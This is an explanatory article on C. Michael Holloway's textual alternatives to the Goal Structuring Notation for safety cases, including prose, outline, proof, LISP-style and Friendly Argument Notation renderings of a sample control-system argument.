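# C. Michael Holloway on Text Alternatives to Graphical Safety-Case Notations

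## Safety arguments as diagrams, and Holloway's objection

A safety case is the argument and evidence with which a system's developers or operators try to show that it is safe enough to use. Regulators in the nuclear, railway, aviation and defence industries often require one. Since the 1990s, many engineers have drawn the argument as a diagram. The best-known way to do this is with the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which uses a small set of labelled shapes joined by directed lines.

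C. Michael Holloway, of NASA's Langley Research Center in Hampton, Virginia, has written on safety arguments and aviation software. In *Safety Case Notations*, presented in October 2008 at an international conference on system safety run by the Institution of Engineering and Technology, he asked whether text would better serve engineers who prefer words to pictures, and sketched five textual forms for a safety argument.

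### What a safety case contains

Safety cases spread after a series of accidents in industries that already had safety standards. Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose 1998 doctoral thesis set out the method for building GSN arguments, names two British examples in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003): the loss of the Piper Alpha oil platform and the Clapham rail crash. According to Kelly, the designers and operators behind these accidents had not ignored safety, but they had failed to show that they had considered it systematically. Under older, prescriptive regulation, an operator claimed safety by meeting the regulator's detailed requirements, whereas a regulator who asks for a safety case requires the operator to make the argument.

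The operator must argue that the system is acceptably safe in a particular context. Kelly chose both qualifications deliberately. Nobody can achieve absolute safety, so the case has to appeal to some notion of tolerable risk. The context matters because almost anything is dangerous if people misuse it (his example is a house-brick).

Holloway divides a safety case into explicit safety requirements, evidence that the system meets them, and an argument linking the evidence to the requirements. He draws on *Combining Software Evidence*, by Weaver, Despotou and colleagues, to explain why both argument and evidence are needed. An argument without evidence should convince nobody, and without an argument, readers can't tell whether or how the evidence bears on the requirements. Practitioners seem to neglect the argument more often than the evidence. Kelly, drawing on his own reviews and on talks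 with other practitioners, describes safety cases with hundreds of pages of analysis but almost no explanation of what the analysis was supposed to establish, so readers had to guess the argument.

The same structure can be used to argue for properties other than safety. Engineers call all such arguments assurance cases, which include safety cases and security cases.

### The six elements of GSN

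Researchers at York developed GSN in the early 1990s, borrowing from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on how arguments are built. Holloway describes six kinds of element, using definitions from W. S. Greenwell's 2007 dissertation at the University of Virginia:

- A goal states a claim that the argument is to establish. A diagram usually has one goal at the top, which the author breaks down into further goals.
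- A strategy describes the method the author used to break a goal down.
- A solution describes the evidence that a goal has been met.
- Context lists information relevant to another element, such as the definitions a reader needs in order to understand a goal.
- An assumption is a statement that the author takes to be true without further argument.
- A justification explains why a solution provides enough evidence to satisfy a goal.

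The technical terms "goal" and "solution" can mislead a newcomer, because a goal is an assertion and a solution is an item such as a test report. Holloway switches to "claim" and "evidence" in his textual versions, and this report uses those words from here on.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British community interest company, gives the current rules for drawing the elements in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). Claims go in rectangles, strategies in parallelograms and references to evidence in circles, while assumptions and justifications go in ovals marked A and J. A line with a solid arrowhead runs from a claim to whatever supports it, and a line with a hollow arrowhead attaches context, an assumption or a justification. The lines may never form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. Context attached to a claim also applies to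 the whole argument beneath that claim, so the author need not repeat it.

### The control-system example

Holloway needed an argument short enough to write out several times but varied enough to test each notation. He adapted one from a 2008 presentation by John McDermid, another York researcher. An almost identical diagram appears in Kelly's (2011) teaching slides, *Introduction to Safety Cases*. The argument does not indicate what the system controls or what its hazards are, and it identifies the supporting documents only as references X, Y and Z.

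The top claim is that the control system is acceptably safe. The example mentions a definition of "acceptably safe" as context for this claim but does not supply it. The two supporting claims are that the engineers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated every identified hazard and that they developed the software to the integrity levels appropriate to those hazards.

A hazard is a dangerous state the system could get into, and mitigating it means making it rare or harmless enough to tolerate. The hazard branch has two pieces of context, a list of hazards and a set of tolerability targets. The list comes from a functional hazard analysis, in which engineers ask what danger would follow if each of the system's functions went wrong. Thomas (2017), in a lecture for Gresham College, describes hazard analysis in general as an attempt to find all such dangerous states. The targets are the highest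 frequencies the engineers may accept for each class of hazard. The strategy is then to take the three identified hazards, H1, H2 and H3, one at a time.

The claim about H1 is that the engineers have eliminated it. The evidence is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design or program behaves as its specification requires. H2 is a catastrophic hazard, with a claimed probability below the limit for that class, one in a million per year. H3 is a major hazard, a less severe class, with a claimed probability below its limit of one in a thousand per year. The evidence for both is fault tree analysis.

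A fault tree starts from the unwanted event and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Where several independent failures must coincide, the analyst multiplies their probabilities; where any one of them would be enough, the analyst adds them, which is close to exact when the numbers are small. Kelly shows a tree for an aircraft that loses all wheel braking with no warning to the crew. Any of three faults can disable the normal brakes, and each has a budget of 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per five-hour flight, or about 10⁻⁴ in total. The alternate brakes have a budget of 5 × 10⁻³. The analyst takes no credit for the emergency brakes or the warning system, which means treating both as certain to fail. The sum is

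10⁻⁴ × 5 × 10⁻³ × 1 × 1 = 5 × 10⁻⁷,

which matches the requirement at the top of the tree. These figures are budgets, so someone still has to show that the real components stay within them. Holloway's example has none of this detail. "Fault tree analysis" is simply the name of a document that a reader would have to go and check.

The software branch relies instead on process evidence, a record of how developers did the work. Its context is the same list of hazards, plus guidelines on the process required for each integrity level. An integrity level is a grade that sets how rigorously developers must work, and higher numbers require stricter methods. The example has two protection systems, which intervene to stop a hazard or limit its effects. The claims are that developers built the primary system to level 4 and the secondary one to level 2. Kelly explains that an argument of this type might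 defend the choice of programming language or the testing regime, and adds that engineers typically regard arguments from process as weaker than arguments about the product.

The example's justifications are the annual limits for H2 and H3 (Kelly's slide has only the one for catastrophic hazards). Holloway's definition of a justification differs from the current standard's. For Holloway, a justification explains why a piece of evidence is sufficient. Under the SCSC rules, an author may attach a justification only to a claim or a strategy, never to evidence. A justification attached to a claim gives the reason for including the claim or for its wording, while one attached to a strategy supports the line of argument. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) follows the newer usage, defining justifications as explanations of why a claim or argument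 is acceptable.

The limit on catastrophic hazards can be read in Holloway's way, as explaining why a fault tree result below one in a million is good enough, or in the SCSC's, as explaining why the claim uses that particular number. The second reading seems more exact, because the limit gives no reason to trust the fault tree. A justification of this sort doesn't show whether the analysts missed a failure or treated two linked failures as independent.

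A later variant of the diagram, in Origin Consulting's *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (2011), includes an assumption that all hazards have been identified and a justification that the apportionment of integrity levels is correct and complete. Holloway's 2008 example includes neither. Its hazard branch covers only *identified* hazards, so the step from there to "acceptably safe" depends on the same assumption.

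### The case for diagrams

According to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, industry relied almost exclusively on narrative text for its safety arguments before GSN, and the results were often unclear, hard to understand and poorly structured. York wrote that account to demonstrate the impact of its own research, so it has an obvious interest in making the earlier text look worse than GSN. Kelly supports the complaint with a passage from a real industrial safety case. In two sentences about hazards associated with warnings, the passage refers the reader to sections of two other documents and becomes ungrammatical.

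Kelly concludes from it that not all engineers who produce safety cases write clear, well-structured English, so the structure of the argument can be ambiguous. A safety case also has to refer to much evidence held elsewhere, and repeated cross-references interrupt the prose. He thinks the biggest problem is making sure that developers, assessors and regulators all understand the argument in the same way, since they have to agree on it and then maintain it for years. Wei, Kelly and colleagues repeat all of these points sixteen years later in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019).

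GSN is meant to help by making the author declare what each statement is and what it supports. According to Kelly, companies that adopted it found that the people involved understood the argument better, debated it better and agreed sooner. He lists users from the Eurofighter's avionics to London Underground's Jubilee Line extension, but he gives no measurements. The SCSC claims more cautiously that an explicit notation *can* improve comprehension, and it illustrates this with a diagram in which a primary protection system has level 4 and a secondary one level 2, as in Holloway's example. A reader could reasonably ask whether anyone had shown those levels to be appropriate to the hazards. The diagram makes this gap easy to see, but a careful reader could also notice it in a well-written paragraph.

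Some of the complaint against text also applies to diagrams. Every GSN shape contains a written statement, and an engineer who writes ambiguous sentences will write them inside boxes as well. The SCSC's guidance warns authors about ambiguity, vagueness and the "essay in the box". The notation can only enforce the marking of structure. Kelly objects to text only when it is the sole medium for a complex argument. He prints a second, short text in which a safety principle is followed by two measures that satisfy it, each with a pointer to the evidence, and he says that well-structured text of this kind can be effective.

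Engineers have largely taken the advocates' side. York, citing figures from the software firm Adelard, reports that 75% of British military aircraft had a safety case based on GSN by 2013. Graphical notations are still the most widely used form, according to *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models*, and the software framework in *OntoGSN* (2025) is built around version 3 of the GSN standard. Such wide adoption is good evidence that many engineers find the diagrams workable, but much weaker evidence about the readers who don't, since a regulator or an employer may require them to use the diagrams anyway.

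### Holloway's objection

Holloway is concerned with those readers. He starts by observing that some people prefer information in pictures and others in words, and adds that one can accept this without accepting any particular theory of learning styles. He thinks the advocates are almost certainly right about people who prefer pictures, who will probably find a GSN diagram easy to create and understand, especially compared with a textual version of the same argument.

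He then writes that people who prefer words seem likely to find a GSN diagram "confusing, or at the very least, unappealing", and that they may struggle to draw diagrams of their own arguments. He supports this only with his own experience, writing "This is certainly true for me." If he is right, a field that publishes its arguments mainly as diagrams serves some of its members badly, and textual alternatives are worth designing.

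This is an argument from preference, backed by one man's experience. Holloway does not estimate how many engineers share his difficulty, and his wording ("seem likely", "may struggle") is suitably tentative. The difference between "confusing" and "unappealing" matters more than his phrasing suggests, because only confusion is a safety problem. An assessor who dislikes diagrams but understands them can still notice that nobody has justified the integrity levels, while one who is confused by them may approve an argument with a gap in it. A preference for words does not by itself show that a person understands diagrams less well, and there is now a good deal of research on this question in the literature on learning styles.

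Holloway offers one piece of evidence beyond his own reasoning. He reports that in earlier work with Greenwell and others on fallacies in safety arguments, the most cogent and easily understood safety case was written in prose. One example doesn't show how prose safety cases usually turn out, and its author may have been an unusually good writer. But it does show that prose need not obscure the argument, though Kelly never claimed otherwise.

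Kelly and Holloway disagree less than their choice of notation suggests. Kelly objects to text that leaves the reader to work out which sentences are claims, which are evidence and how they connect. His objection does not apply to text that labels these explicitly, as most of Holloway's five forms do.

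## Five ways to write the same argument in words

Holloway's five forms range from ordinary paragraphs to something close to program code. He wrote out the whole control-system example in each and put most of his effort into the last two, which borrow from geometry and programming. The branch about hazard H2 is enough to show how the forms differ. It consists of a claim (the engineers have sufficiently mitigated H2), a piece of evidence (the fault tree analysis) and a justification (the limit for catastrophic hazards). It also relies on two pieces of context from higher in the argument, the list of hazards and the tolerability targets.

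The SCSC's short procedure for turning a written safety argument into a diagram is a convenient measure of how much work readers must do to follow a text. The analyst first highlights the claims, assumptions, evidence and other elements in colour, then works out which of them support which, cross-referencing the document where the links aren't obvious. Finally, the analyst draws the diagram.

### Normal prose

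In normal prose the author uses no labels and joins claims to reasons with words such as "because" and "given". The H2 branch might read:

> H2 would be catastrophic, so we can accept it only if its probability is below one in a million per year. Our fault tree analysis puts it below that figure, so we regard H2 as sufficiently mitigated.

Anyone who knows the subject can read this, and the author has room to add a few sentences on why the fault tree deserves trust. But a reader who wants the structure has to identify the parts of the argument and work out how they connect. This takes some care. For example, Holloway gives the limit for H2 its own clause but includes the limit for H3 in the sentence about the fault tree, so two statements that serve the same purpose look different.

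Holloway's main argument for prose is that lawyers and philosophers, who care a great deal about coherent argument, write almost entirely in paragraphs. His examples include Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* and a 2003 US Supreme Court ruling. Researchers in both fields have experimented with diagrams, and a New York law school held a conference on them in 2007, but diagrams have generally not been popular. He admits that legal prose can be bland and heavily footnoted.

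The comparison shows that prose can carry long and difficult arguments, but it is less clear that prose suits safety cases. Lawyers spend years learning to read and write this way, and in court the other side has every reason to look for weak steps. A safety case may have no such opponent. Engineers must also keep revising it as the system changes, whereas a judgment is finished once the court publishes it. And if lawyers' customary use of prose counts as evidence for prose, then GSN's popularity among engineers counts as evidence for GSN.

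Critics of prose often say that the structure of an argument is hard to see in it. Holloway replies in a footnote by citing the earlier study in which the clearest safety case was written in prose. For that study, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006), two reviewers looked for faulty reasoning in three published safety cases. Both found the same case the most compelling. It was 22 pages of bulleted text about storing radioactive waste in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland. They settled on only two fallacies in it, compared with 29 and 14 in the two air traffic cases. For those two, they read only the parts in GSN, which were nine and two pages long.

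These numbers favor prose over diagrams, but Greenwell and colleagues were cataloguing fallacies, not comparing notations. The three cases had different subjects, and both air traffic cases were preliminary. Fifteen of the 29 fallacies came from a single inference that the argument repeated. The Opalinus Clay report also gives each major safety claim its own subsection, followed by the arguments for it, so it is closer to an outline than to ordinary paragraphs.

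More seriously, reviewers can count only the fallacies they notice. One of the air traffic diagrams offers four statements in support of the claim that there is enough evidence for the design of flight crew training, but only one is relevant. The mismatch is fairly easy to see in a diagram but might escape notice in a paragraph. The low count for the Opalinus Clay could therefore reflect a better argument or flaws that were harder to find. The reviewers' opinion that the argument was compelling is consistent with both explanations.

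Restating claims in full sentences gives an author more chances to change them by accident, as Holloway does once in his prose version. In his opening paragraph, he claims that the engineers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all identified hazards. In the next paragraph, he writes that the hazards have been "identified or sufficiently mitigated". Taken literally, the new claim is true of any system, because every identified hazard has been identified. The surrounding text makes it clear that he means "eliminated", so the slip does no harm here, but it is easy to miss.

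Engineers still write safety cases in prose. According to *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024), free text is a typical choice in industry because it is flexible and developers don't have to learn a notation, while GSN is very popular among researchers. Of the practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 13 (68%) had used narrative text, only two of them exclusively, and 17 (89%) had used a structured notation such as GSN.

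### Structured prose

Structured prose keeps the sentences but requires the author to name the critical parts of the argument. The H2 branch becomes:

> Our **claim** is that we have sufficiently mitigated the catastrophic hazard H2. The **evidence** is a fault tree analysis that puts its probability below one in a million per year. Our **justification** for relying on this evidence is that we tolerate catastrophic hazards up to that limit.

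The author has now done the highlighting for the reader. Labels can also expose a weak point, such as the use of a limit as a reason to trust a fault tree. Readers would be less likely to notice it if the same words were joined by "and" in ordinary prose.

The reader still has to trace the links between the parts through the sentences. Holloway makes this easier by numbering the two main sub-claims, so he can later write "sub-claim 1" instead of restating the hazard claim. This also prevents the slip he made in his prose version.

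Authors can still label inconsistently. In the software branch, Holloway labels the context and the process evidence, but not the claims that the two protection systems reached their integrity levels. Labels can also seem unnecessary to some readers. One participant in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* complained that structured notations add unnecessary material, such as context and solutions, to what ought to be premises and reasoning. Structured prose uses much the same categories, so the complaint applies to it too.

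Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, describe this form as a remedy for the wordiness, ambiguity and lack of structure typical of normal prose. *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023) uses it in place of diagrams and notes that one can convert the result to GSN, which suggests that the labels preserve most of what a diagram contains.

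In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) are less favourable to text in general. They repeat Kelly's complaints and write that graphical notations address them, though putting unclear English into a diagram does not make it clearer.

### Argument outline

An outline replaces the sentences of an essay with short declarative statements like those inside GSN shapes. Indentation and numbering show how they connect. Holloway based his format on one suggested by the Software Engineering Institute, a US research centre. With the claim above it included, the H2 branch looks like this:

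```
Claim 1.1: We have eliminated or sufficiently
           mitigated every identified hazard.
Context 1.1-a: Tolerability targets (reference Z).
Context 1.1-b: List of hazards (reference Y).
Strategy 1.1: Take H1, H2 and H3 in turn.
```

    Claim 1.1.2: H2 has a yearly probability below 10⁻⁶.
    Justification 1.1.2: Catastrophic hazards have
                         a yearly limit of 10⁻⁶.
    Evidence 1.1.2: Fault tree analysis.
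```

The numbers show which claim each item supports. Claim 1.1.2 supports claim 1.1, which supports claim 1, and the evidence has the same number as the claim it supports. A reader can quickly see whether every branch ends in evidence.

An outline has more trouble with context that two branches share. The list of hazards matters to both the hazard branch (claim 1.1) and the software branch (claim 1.2), but context under claim 1.1 does not cover claim 1.2. In a diagram, the author can draw a second line to the same box, whereas in the outline Holloway has to add an entry under claim 1.2 that refers back to context 1.1-b. If he repeated the whole entry instead, anyone revising the list would have to remember to change both copies. The cross-reference avoids this, though it will point to the wrong entry if someone renumbers the outline without updating the reference.

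The short statements also leave out steps. Both prose versions include the conclusion that H2 has been sufficiently mitigated. The outline gives only a probability for H2, and the reader has to compare it with the limit to reach that conclusion. The outline also doesn't state that H2 is a catastrophic hazard, although the limit is relevant only if it is.

The outline also loses a claim in the software branch. Both prose versions describe the primary protection system as developed to the "required" level 4, and the word "required" alone expresses the claim that the hazards call for level 4. The outline omits that word and records only the level that the developers reached.

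### Mathematical proof

School geometry proofs have two columns, with statements on the left and the reason for each on the right. A reason can be a fact given at the start or the numbers of other lines. Holloway adapts this layout by writing a separate block for each main claim, with a short name and its own list of givens. The block he calls HazardsHandled has the tolerability targets as given A and the list of hazards as given B. Its lines on H2 amount to the following:

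| Statement | Reason |
|---|---|
| 2. H2 has a yearly probability below 10⁻⁶. | Fault tree analysis |
| 3. The yearly limit for a catastrophic hazard is 10⁻⁶. | Given A |
| 4. We have mitigated H2. | Lines 2 and 3 |

This version restores the conclusion missing from the outline and the two statements that support it. It also shows where each piece of context matters. The outline applies the tolerability targets to the whole hazard branch, but here only the two lines that state limits cite them.

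Holloway writes "establish" where a geometric proof would use "prove", because safety arguments are rarely deductive. True premises guarantee the conclusion of a deductive argument, but in an inductive argument they only make it likely, and new evidence can still overturn it.

Graydon (2015), in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, gives an example that closely resembles the hazard branch. It argues that the engineers manage all the hazards because they searched for hazards adequately and manage every one they identified. An accident from an unidentified hazard would refute the conclusion. Assuming that the engineers identified every hazard would make the argument deductive, but Graydon observes that this only moves the uncertainty elsewhere. The word "establish" is a reminder of that uncertainty, though an argument that looks like a geometry proof may still seem certain.

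The other departure is that a line may rely on a later result. The first block supports the claim that the control system is acceptably safe by citing HazardsHandled and a software block called ProcessAcceptable, both of which come later. This keeps the main claim at the top, where readers of safety cases expect it, but it also makes it possible to argue in a circle by accident, which can't happen when every line cites only earlier lines. Someone therefore has to check that no later block depends on the claim it is supposed to support, and in this example none does.

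The layout helps most in the software branch. Holloway needs two lines to conclude that the primary protection system reached the appropriate level. One states that the system's hazards require level 4, and the other states that the developers worked to level 4. The outline omits the first. He supports it only with the list of hazards and the process guidelines, so he hasn't shown that level 4 is right. But an assessor now has a specific statement to challenge and knows which two documents to consult.

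The layout also lets a reader catch an error in Holloway's own example. The last line of the hazard block concludes that the engineers have dealt with all the identified hazards, citing given B, line 4 (on H2) and line 7 (on H3). It omits line 1, which states that they have eliminated H1, and no other line uses that statement. The listed reasons therefore cover only two of the three hazards in the conclusion. The error is easy to fix, and a reader who knows nothing about the system can find it by checking that some later line uses each statement.

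The same check also shows that no line cites the definition of "acceptably safe", which the first block lists as a given, although the conclusion surely depends on what the phrase means. Checking whether the cited lines are enough shows that lines 2 and 3 support line 4 only if H2 is catastrophic. No line states this, though it presumably comes from the hazard analysis.

The omission of H1 counts against the proof layout as well as for it. In a proof, the author has to write out every link, which helps expose mistakes but also creates opportunities to make them. In the outline, the claim about H1 supports claim 1.1 by its position, so the author can't forget to cite it.

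### LISP style

LISP is a family of programming languages in which everything is a list in parentheses, with the operation first. To add two and three, a programmer writes `(+ 2 3)`. Holloway chose it partly because people have used notations based on LISP for many purposes, including ACL2, a system for proving theorems by computer. In his version the first word of each list is a familiar label such as "claim" or "context", and it applies to everything that follows inside the same parentheses. The H2 branch becomes:

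```lisp
(context HazardList
  (context Targets
    (claim HazardsHandled
      (strategy EachHazard
        (claim H2Mitigated
          (justification CatastrophicLimit)
          (evidence FaultTree))))))
```

Nesting shows which claims a piece of context covers. In the full example, the list of hazards encloses both main branches, the tolerability targets enclose only the hazard branch, and the process guidelines enclose only the software branch. Holloway therefore writes the list of hazards once, without the cross-reference that the outline needs. A justification encloses nothing and sits beside the evidence inside a single claim. This matches the SCSC's rules, under which a justification, unlike context, applies only to the element it is attached to.

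Nesting can't express every arrangement. Suppose one piece of context applies to branches A and B, and another to branches B and C. Neither can enclose the other without covering a branch it shouldn't, so the writer has to repeat one of them. A diagram can link each piece of context to both of its branches without repeating anything. The control-system example is too small to have this problem.

The main drawback is the short names. The one-in-a-million limit isn't in the listing, so a reader has to look up `CatastrophicLimit` in a separate list of definitions. Holloway's own names are even shorter (`CatHaz`, `ArgOveHaz`), and he provides no such list, although a patient reader could work out most of them from his other versions. One advantage of the names is that they can show when two claims share evidence. Holloway cites the same `FTA` under H2 and H3, which suggests that a flaw in one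 analysis could undermine both claims. The outline has "fault tree analysis" in two places but doesn't make clear whether these are the same document.

A strict format like this should also suit software. A simple program could check that the parentheses match and that every branch ends in evidence, but it could not check whether the evidence is good or whether a name means the same thing throughout. Graydon illustrates the problem of shifting meanings with a fictional Desert Bank. Given that banks are next to rivers and that Desert Bank is a bank, a logic program derives that Desert Bank is next to a river. The reasoning is valid in form, so only a person who knows the two meanings of "bank" will see the mistake.

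Graydon also warns that formal notation can shrink the audience for a safety argument, because managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors may never have studied symbolic logic. He is writing about full logical languages, whereas the LISP style is much simpler, with five labels and one rule about parentheses. But of the five styles, it reads least like ordinary text, so it is an odd choice for people who have difficulty with GSN because they prefer words.

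### The five forms compared

Holloway did not evaluate the forms. The comparison below is this reference's own analysis, based on how he wrote the control-system example in each.

| Form | Explicit structure | Scope of context | Room for explanation | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prose | Low; depends on words such as "because" | Readers infer it from the wording | Ample | None |
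| Structured prose | Moderate; labels show what each part is | The author states it in words | Ample | A little, to learn the labels |
| Argument outline | High; numbers and indentation show the links | A numbered claim and everything beneath it; shared context needs a cross-reference | Little | A little, to learn the labels |
| Mathematical proof | Very high; each line lists its reasons | One block, with the lines that use it citing it | Some, if the author adds lines | Moderate, to trace reasons between lines and blocks |
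| LISP style | High; parentheses show the links | Everything inside the parentheses | Almost none without separate definitions | The most, to read the nesting and look up names |

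## From report and table formats to the Friendly Argument Notation

Nine years later, Holloway and Emily Heavner, an intern at Langley, proposed two more formats, this time drawing on psychological research about how people read (Heavner and Holloway, 2017, *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*). In 2020 Holloway published the Friendly Argument Notation (FAN), which also uses plain English but marks each part of an argument with a fixed phrase.

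### The monograph and the table

The monograph resembles a short technical report in four parts. The first part states the top conclusion and any context or assumptions that apply to the whole argument. The second part is an indented list of premises, ordered from the most general to the most specific. The third part presents the argument in the opposite order, so readers see the support for each statement before they rely on it. The last part is a glossary.

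The tabular format replaces the third part with a three-column table that gives a label, a conclusion and the argument for it. The conclusion comes before its support, as in Holloway's 2008 proof layout, so a reader who already accepts it can skip to the next row. The other parts are the same in both formats, and an author can use both in one document.

Heavner and Holloway recommend the monograph for assessors who are new to the subject and the table, which can leave steps out, for experts. They cite work by the psychologist Walter Kintsch and others, in which newcomers benefited from a text that spelled out every step, while readers who knew the subject learned more by filling gaps themselves. They base the reversed order of the premise list on studies in which readers solved problems better when the outline they had seen did not match the order of the text.

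These studies tested how well people remember and use what they read, which is only part of an assessor's job. Filling a gap in a text gives a student practice in the subject, but an assessor who does so may supply a reason the author never had, and so approve an argument with a missing step. The formats also differ less in practice than the advice implies. For hazard H2, both versions of the control-system example cite a fault tree analysis and the tolerability targets, in nearly the same words.

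Their other main rule is to state each assumption or piece of context once, at the highest conclusion to which it applies. They warn that repetition may give an assessor more confidence than the system deserves. Their own table breaks this rule. The opening part assumes that the engineers have identified all *software* hazards, and a later row repeats the assumption for all hazards, a much broader claim. An assessor could reasonably ask which they meant. Heavner and Holloway did not test either format, though they sketched an experiment to do so.

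### The parts of a FAN argument

Holloway (2020), in *The Friendly Argument Notation (FAN)*, lists four differences from existing notations. FAN is closer to traditional ideas about argument, allows more freedom of expression, has a place for counter-arguments and requires less knowledge of computer science. He adds that only time and use will show how much these differences help. The current rules come from Holloway (2023), in *The Friendly Argument Notation (FAN)*, a revision under the same title. It defines the parts as follows:

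- A conclusion is the statement that the author wants the audience to believe, meaning to accept as true.
- A premise is a statement that the author thinks the audience already believes.
- Reasoning states why the author thinks the premises should lead the audience to believe the conclusion.
- A binding ties a term in the argument to its definition, or to a thing or document in the world.
- A defeater is a statement that may stop the audience from believing the conclusion.

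This list is shorter than GSN's, mainly because evidence and assumptions have no category of their own. Wasson and Holloway (2022), in *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)*, treat both as premises. "Evidence" is a premise that the author is certain the audience believes, and an "assumption" is one that the author is not prepared to justify. Much of GSN's context becomes bindings, and its strategies become reasoning.

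The author writes the parts in a fixed order, each under a set phrase:

```
believing
  (one conclusion)
is justified by applying
  (reasoning)
to these premises
  (one or more premises)
with
  (term) : (definition or reference)
unless
  (one or more defeaters)
```

Bindings and defeaters are optional and can come in either order. Holloway calls one such unit an atomic argument. A compound argument is a series of atomic arguments, in which a premise of one is usually the conclusion of another. The author can put a label in curly braces after a statement and use the label later instead of retyping the statement.

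FAN ignores any other words on the same line as a set phrase, so "with these bindings" means the same as "with". A set phrase at the beginning of a statement is always treated as a set phrase. A program that followed the rules literally would therefore treat a premise beginning "With both protection systems running" as the start of a list of bindings, though a human reader would understand what the author meant.

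Bindings in FAN apply to the whole document, and the author may collect them all at the beginning. In the LISP form of 2008, context covers only what its parentheses enclose. Two branches of a FAN argument can therefore easily share a list of hazards. But the position of a binding no longer shows which claims depend on it, so the author must mark the bound term wherever it appears, for example with angle brackets.

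A term must also have the same binding throughout. Holloway gives an example of invalid use in which "correctness" has one definition in the first argument and another in the second. The rule would help with Graydon's Desert Bank only if the author had realised that "bank" needed a binding.

### Evidence as a statement

Every conclusion, premise and defeater in FAN must be a proposition, a statement that can be true or false. "The test results report" is not an acceptable premise, because it only names a document. A GSN solution such as "fault tree analysis" under H2 does the same, so readers have to infer what the analysis showed from the claim above it. A FAN author has to write, for instance, that the analysis gives H2 a yearly probability below one in a million, which an assessor can check against the report.

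The 2017 monograph would fail this test because its premise list includes "Probability of Hazard H2 occurring", which names a quantity without giving a value (the table has the full statement). But the test would miss another problem in the same list, which shortens the claim about hazards to "All identified hazards have been eliminated". FAN would accept this entry because it is a proposition, even though the argument treats H2 and H3 as merely unlikely.

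*Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance* (McCardel, Holloway and colleagues, 2023) gives the philosophical case for the rule. Suppose there is a rock on the floor beyond a broken window. The rock could support the claim that a rock broke the window or that a rock scratched the floor. It supports the claim about the window only if it was not there before the window broke. Someone who simply calls the rock "evidence" leaves out both the claim and this premise.

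They recommend imagining a well-informed opponent who accepts the evidence but rejects the conclusion. The argument's author then adds as premises the beliefs that this opponent might dispute. Holloway (2022) condenses the idea to the maxim "Evidence is not special" in *The Overarching Properties & Overarching Properties Related Arguments Part 2*.

The rule still allows statements that convey very little. One of Holloway's examples has the premise "The test results are available for review", which would be true even if every test had failed. The rule is also easy to overlook. In an exercise by Wasson and Holloway, three premises are just the names of artifacts, but the syntax is still approved in the model answer.

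### What changed in 2023

The 2020 version required every argument to state its reasoning. The 2023 version lets the author go straight from the conclusion to the premises with the phrase "is justified by these premises". It also lets the author replace "justified" with "required", but only when the argument is deductive, as in the syllogism about Socrates being mortal.

The set phrases became stricter. In 2020 only the opening words "is" and "to" mattered, so an author with one premise could write "to this premise". The current rules require "to these premises" even for a single premise. Holloway also says the new version relaxes the rules on labels, but his list of changes seems to describe the opposite, since it replaces a sentence that had allowed labels in inappropriate places.

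Allowing authors to omit the reasoning has a drawback that Holloway and Wasson had themselves pointed out in *A Primer on Argument Assessment* (2021). Their example is the claim that Joe is an excellent baseball player because he plays on an excellent team. In prose, a reader might miss the flaw. In the original FAN, the author has to write something after "is justified by applying", and can think only of "the fallacy of division", the mistake of assuming that what is true of a whole is true of its parts. Under the 2023 rules, the author can avoid this difficulty by leaving the reasoning out.

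On the other hand, stated reasoning is often uninformative, and an argument is easier to read without entries such as "conjunction" or "examination of test results". But authors can now also skip reasoning they find hard to state, which is probably when they most need to state it.

### The control-system example in FAN

The version below is this reference's own rendering under the 2023 rules. A backslash means that the statement continues on the next line.

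```
with these bindings
  <acceptably safe> : as defined in a document still to be named
  <hazard list> : reference Y, from the functional hazard analysis
  <targets> : the tolerability targets in reference Z
  <guidelines> : the process guidelines for each integrity level
  <FTA> : the fault tree analysis of H2 and H3
  <verification report> : the formal verification report on H1

believing
  The control system is <acceptably safe>
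is justified by these premises
  We eliminated or sufficiently mitigated \
  every hazard on the <hazard list> {Hazards}
  We built the software to the appropriate integrity levels {Software}
unless
  The functional hazard analysis missed a hazard

believing
  {Hazards}
is required by these premises
  The <hazard list> contains only H1, H2 and H3
  We eliminated H1 {H1-gone}
  We sufficiently mitigated H2 {H2-low}
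  We sufficiently mitigated H3 {H3-low}

believing
  {H1-gone}
is justified by these premises
  The <verification report> shows that H1 cannot occur

believing
  {H2-low}
is justified by these premises
  H2 is a catastrophic hazard
  The <targets> limit catastrophic hazards to one in a million per year
  The <FTA> puts H2 below one in a million per year

believing
  {H3-low}
is justified by these premises
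  H3 is a major hazard
  The <targets> limit major hazards to one in a thousand per year
  The <FTA> puts H3 below one in a thousand per year

believing
  {Software}
is justified by these premises
  H1, H2 and H3 call for level 4 in the primary protection system
  We met the <guidelines> for level 4 in the primary protection system
  H1, H2 and H3 call for level 2 in the secondary protection system
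  We met the <guidelines> for level 2 in the secondary protection system
```

Only the second argument uses "required". If the list contains three hazards and the engineers have dealt with all three, they have dealt with every hazard on the list. The arguments for H2 and H3 use "justified" because a fault tree can be wrong. The rendering also states that H2 is catastrophic, which Holloway's outline and proof both left out. FAN did not make this necessary, since a version without that premise would still be valid.

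The defeater belongs to the top argument. If the analysts missed a hazard, the second argument is unaffected, because the engineers have still dealt with everything on the list. But the step from the list to "acceptably safe" fails. In the 2008 example, that step depended on an unstated assumption.

Holloway uses an argument that Sam is eligible to be US President to show how an author might respond to a defeater. A constitutional expert objects that Sam may already have won two presidential elections, so the author adds the premise that Sam has never been President. An author could likewise add a premise to a safety argument that the hazard analysis found every significant hazard, and then argue for that premise.

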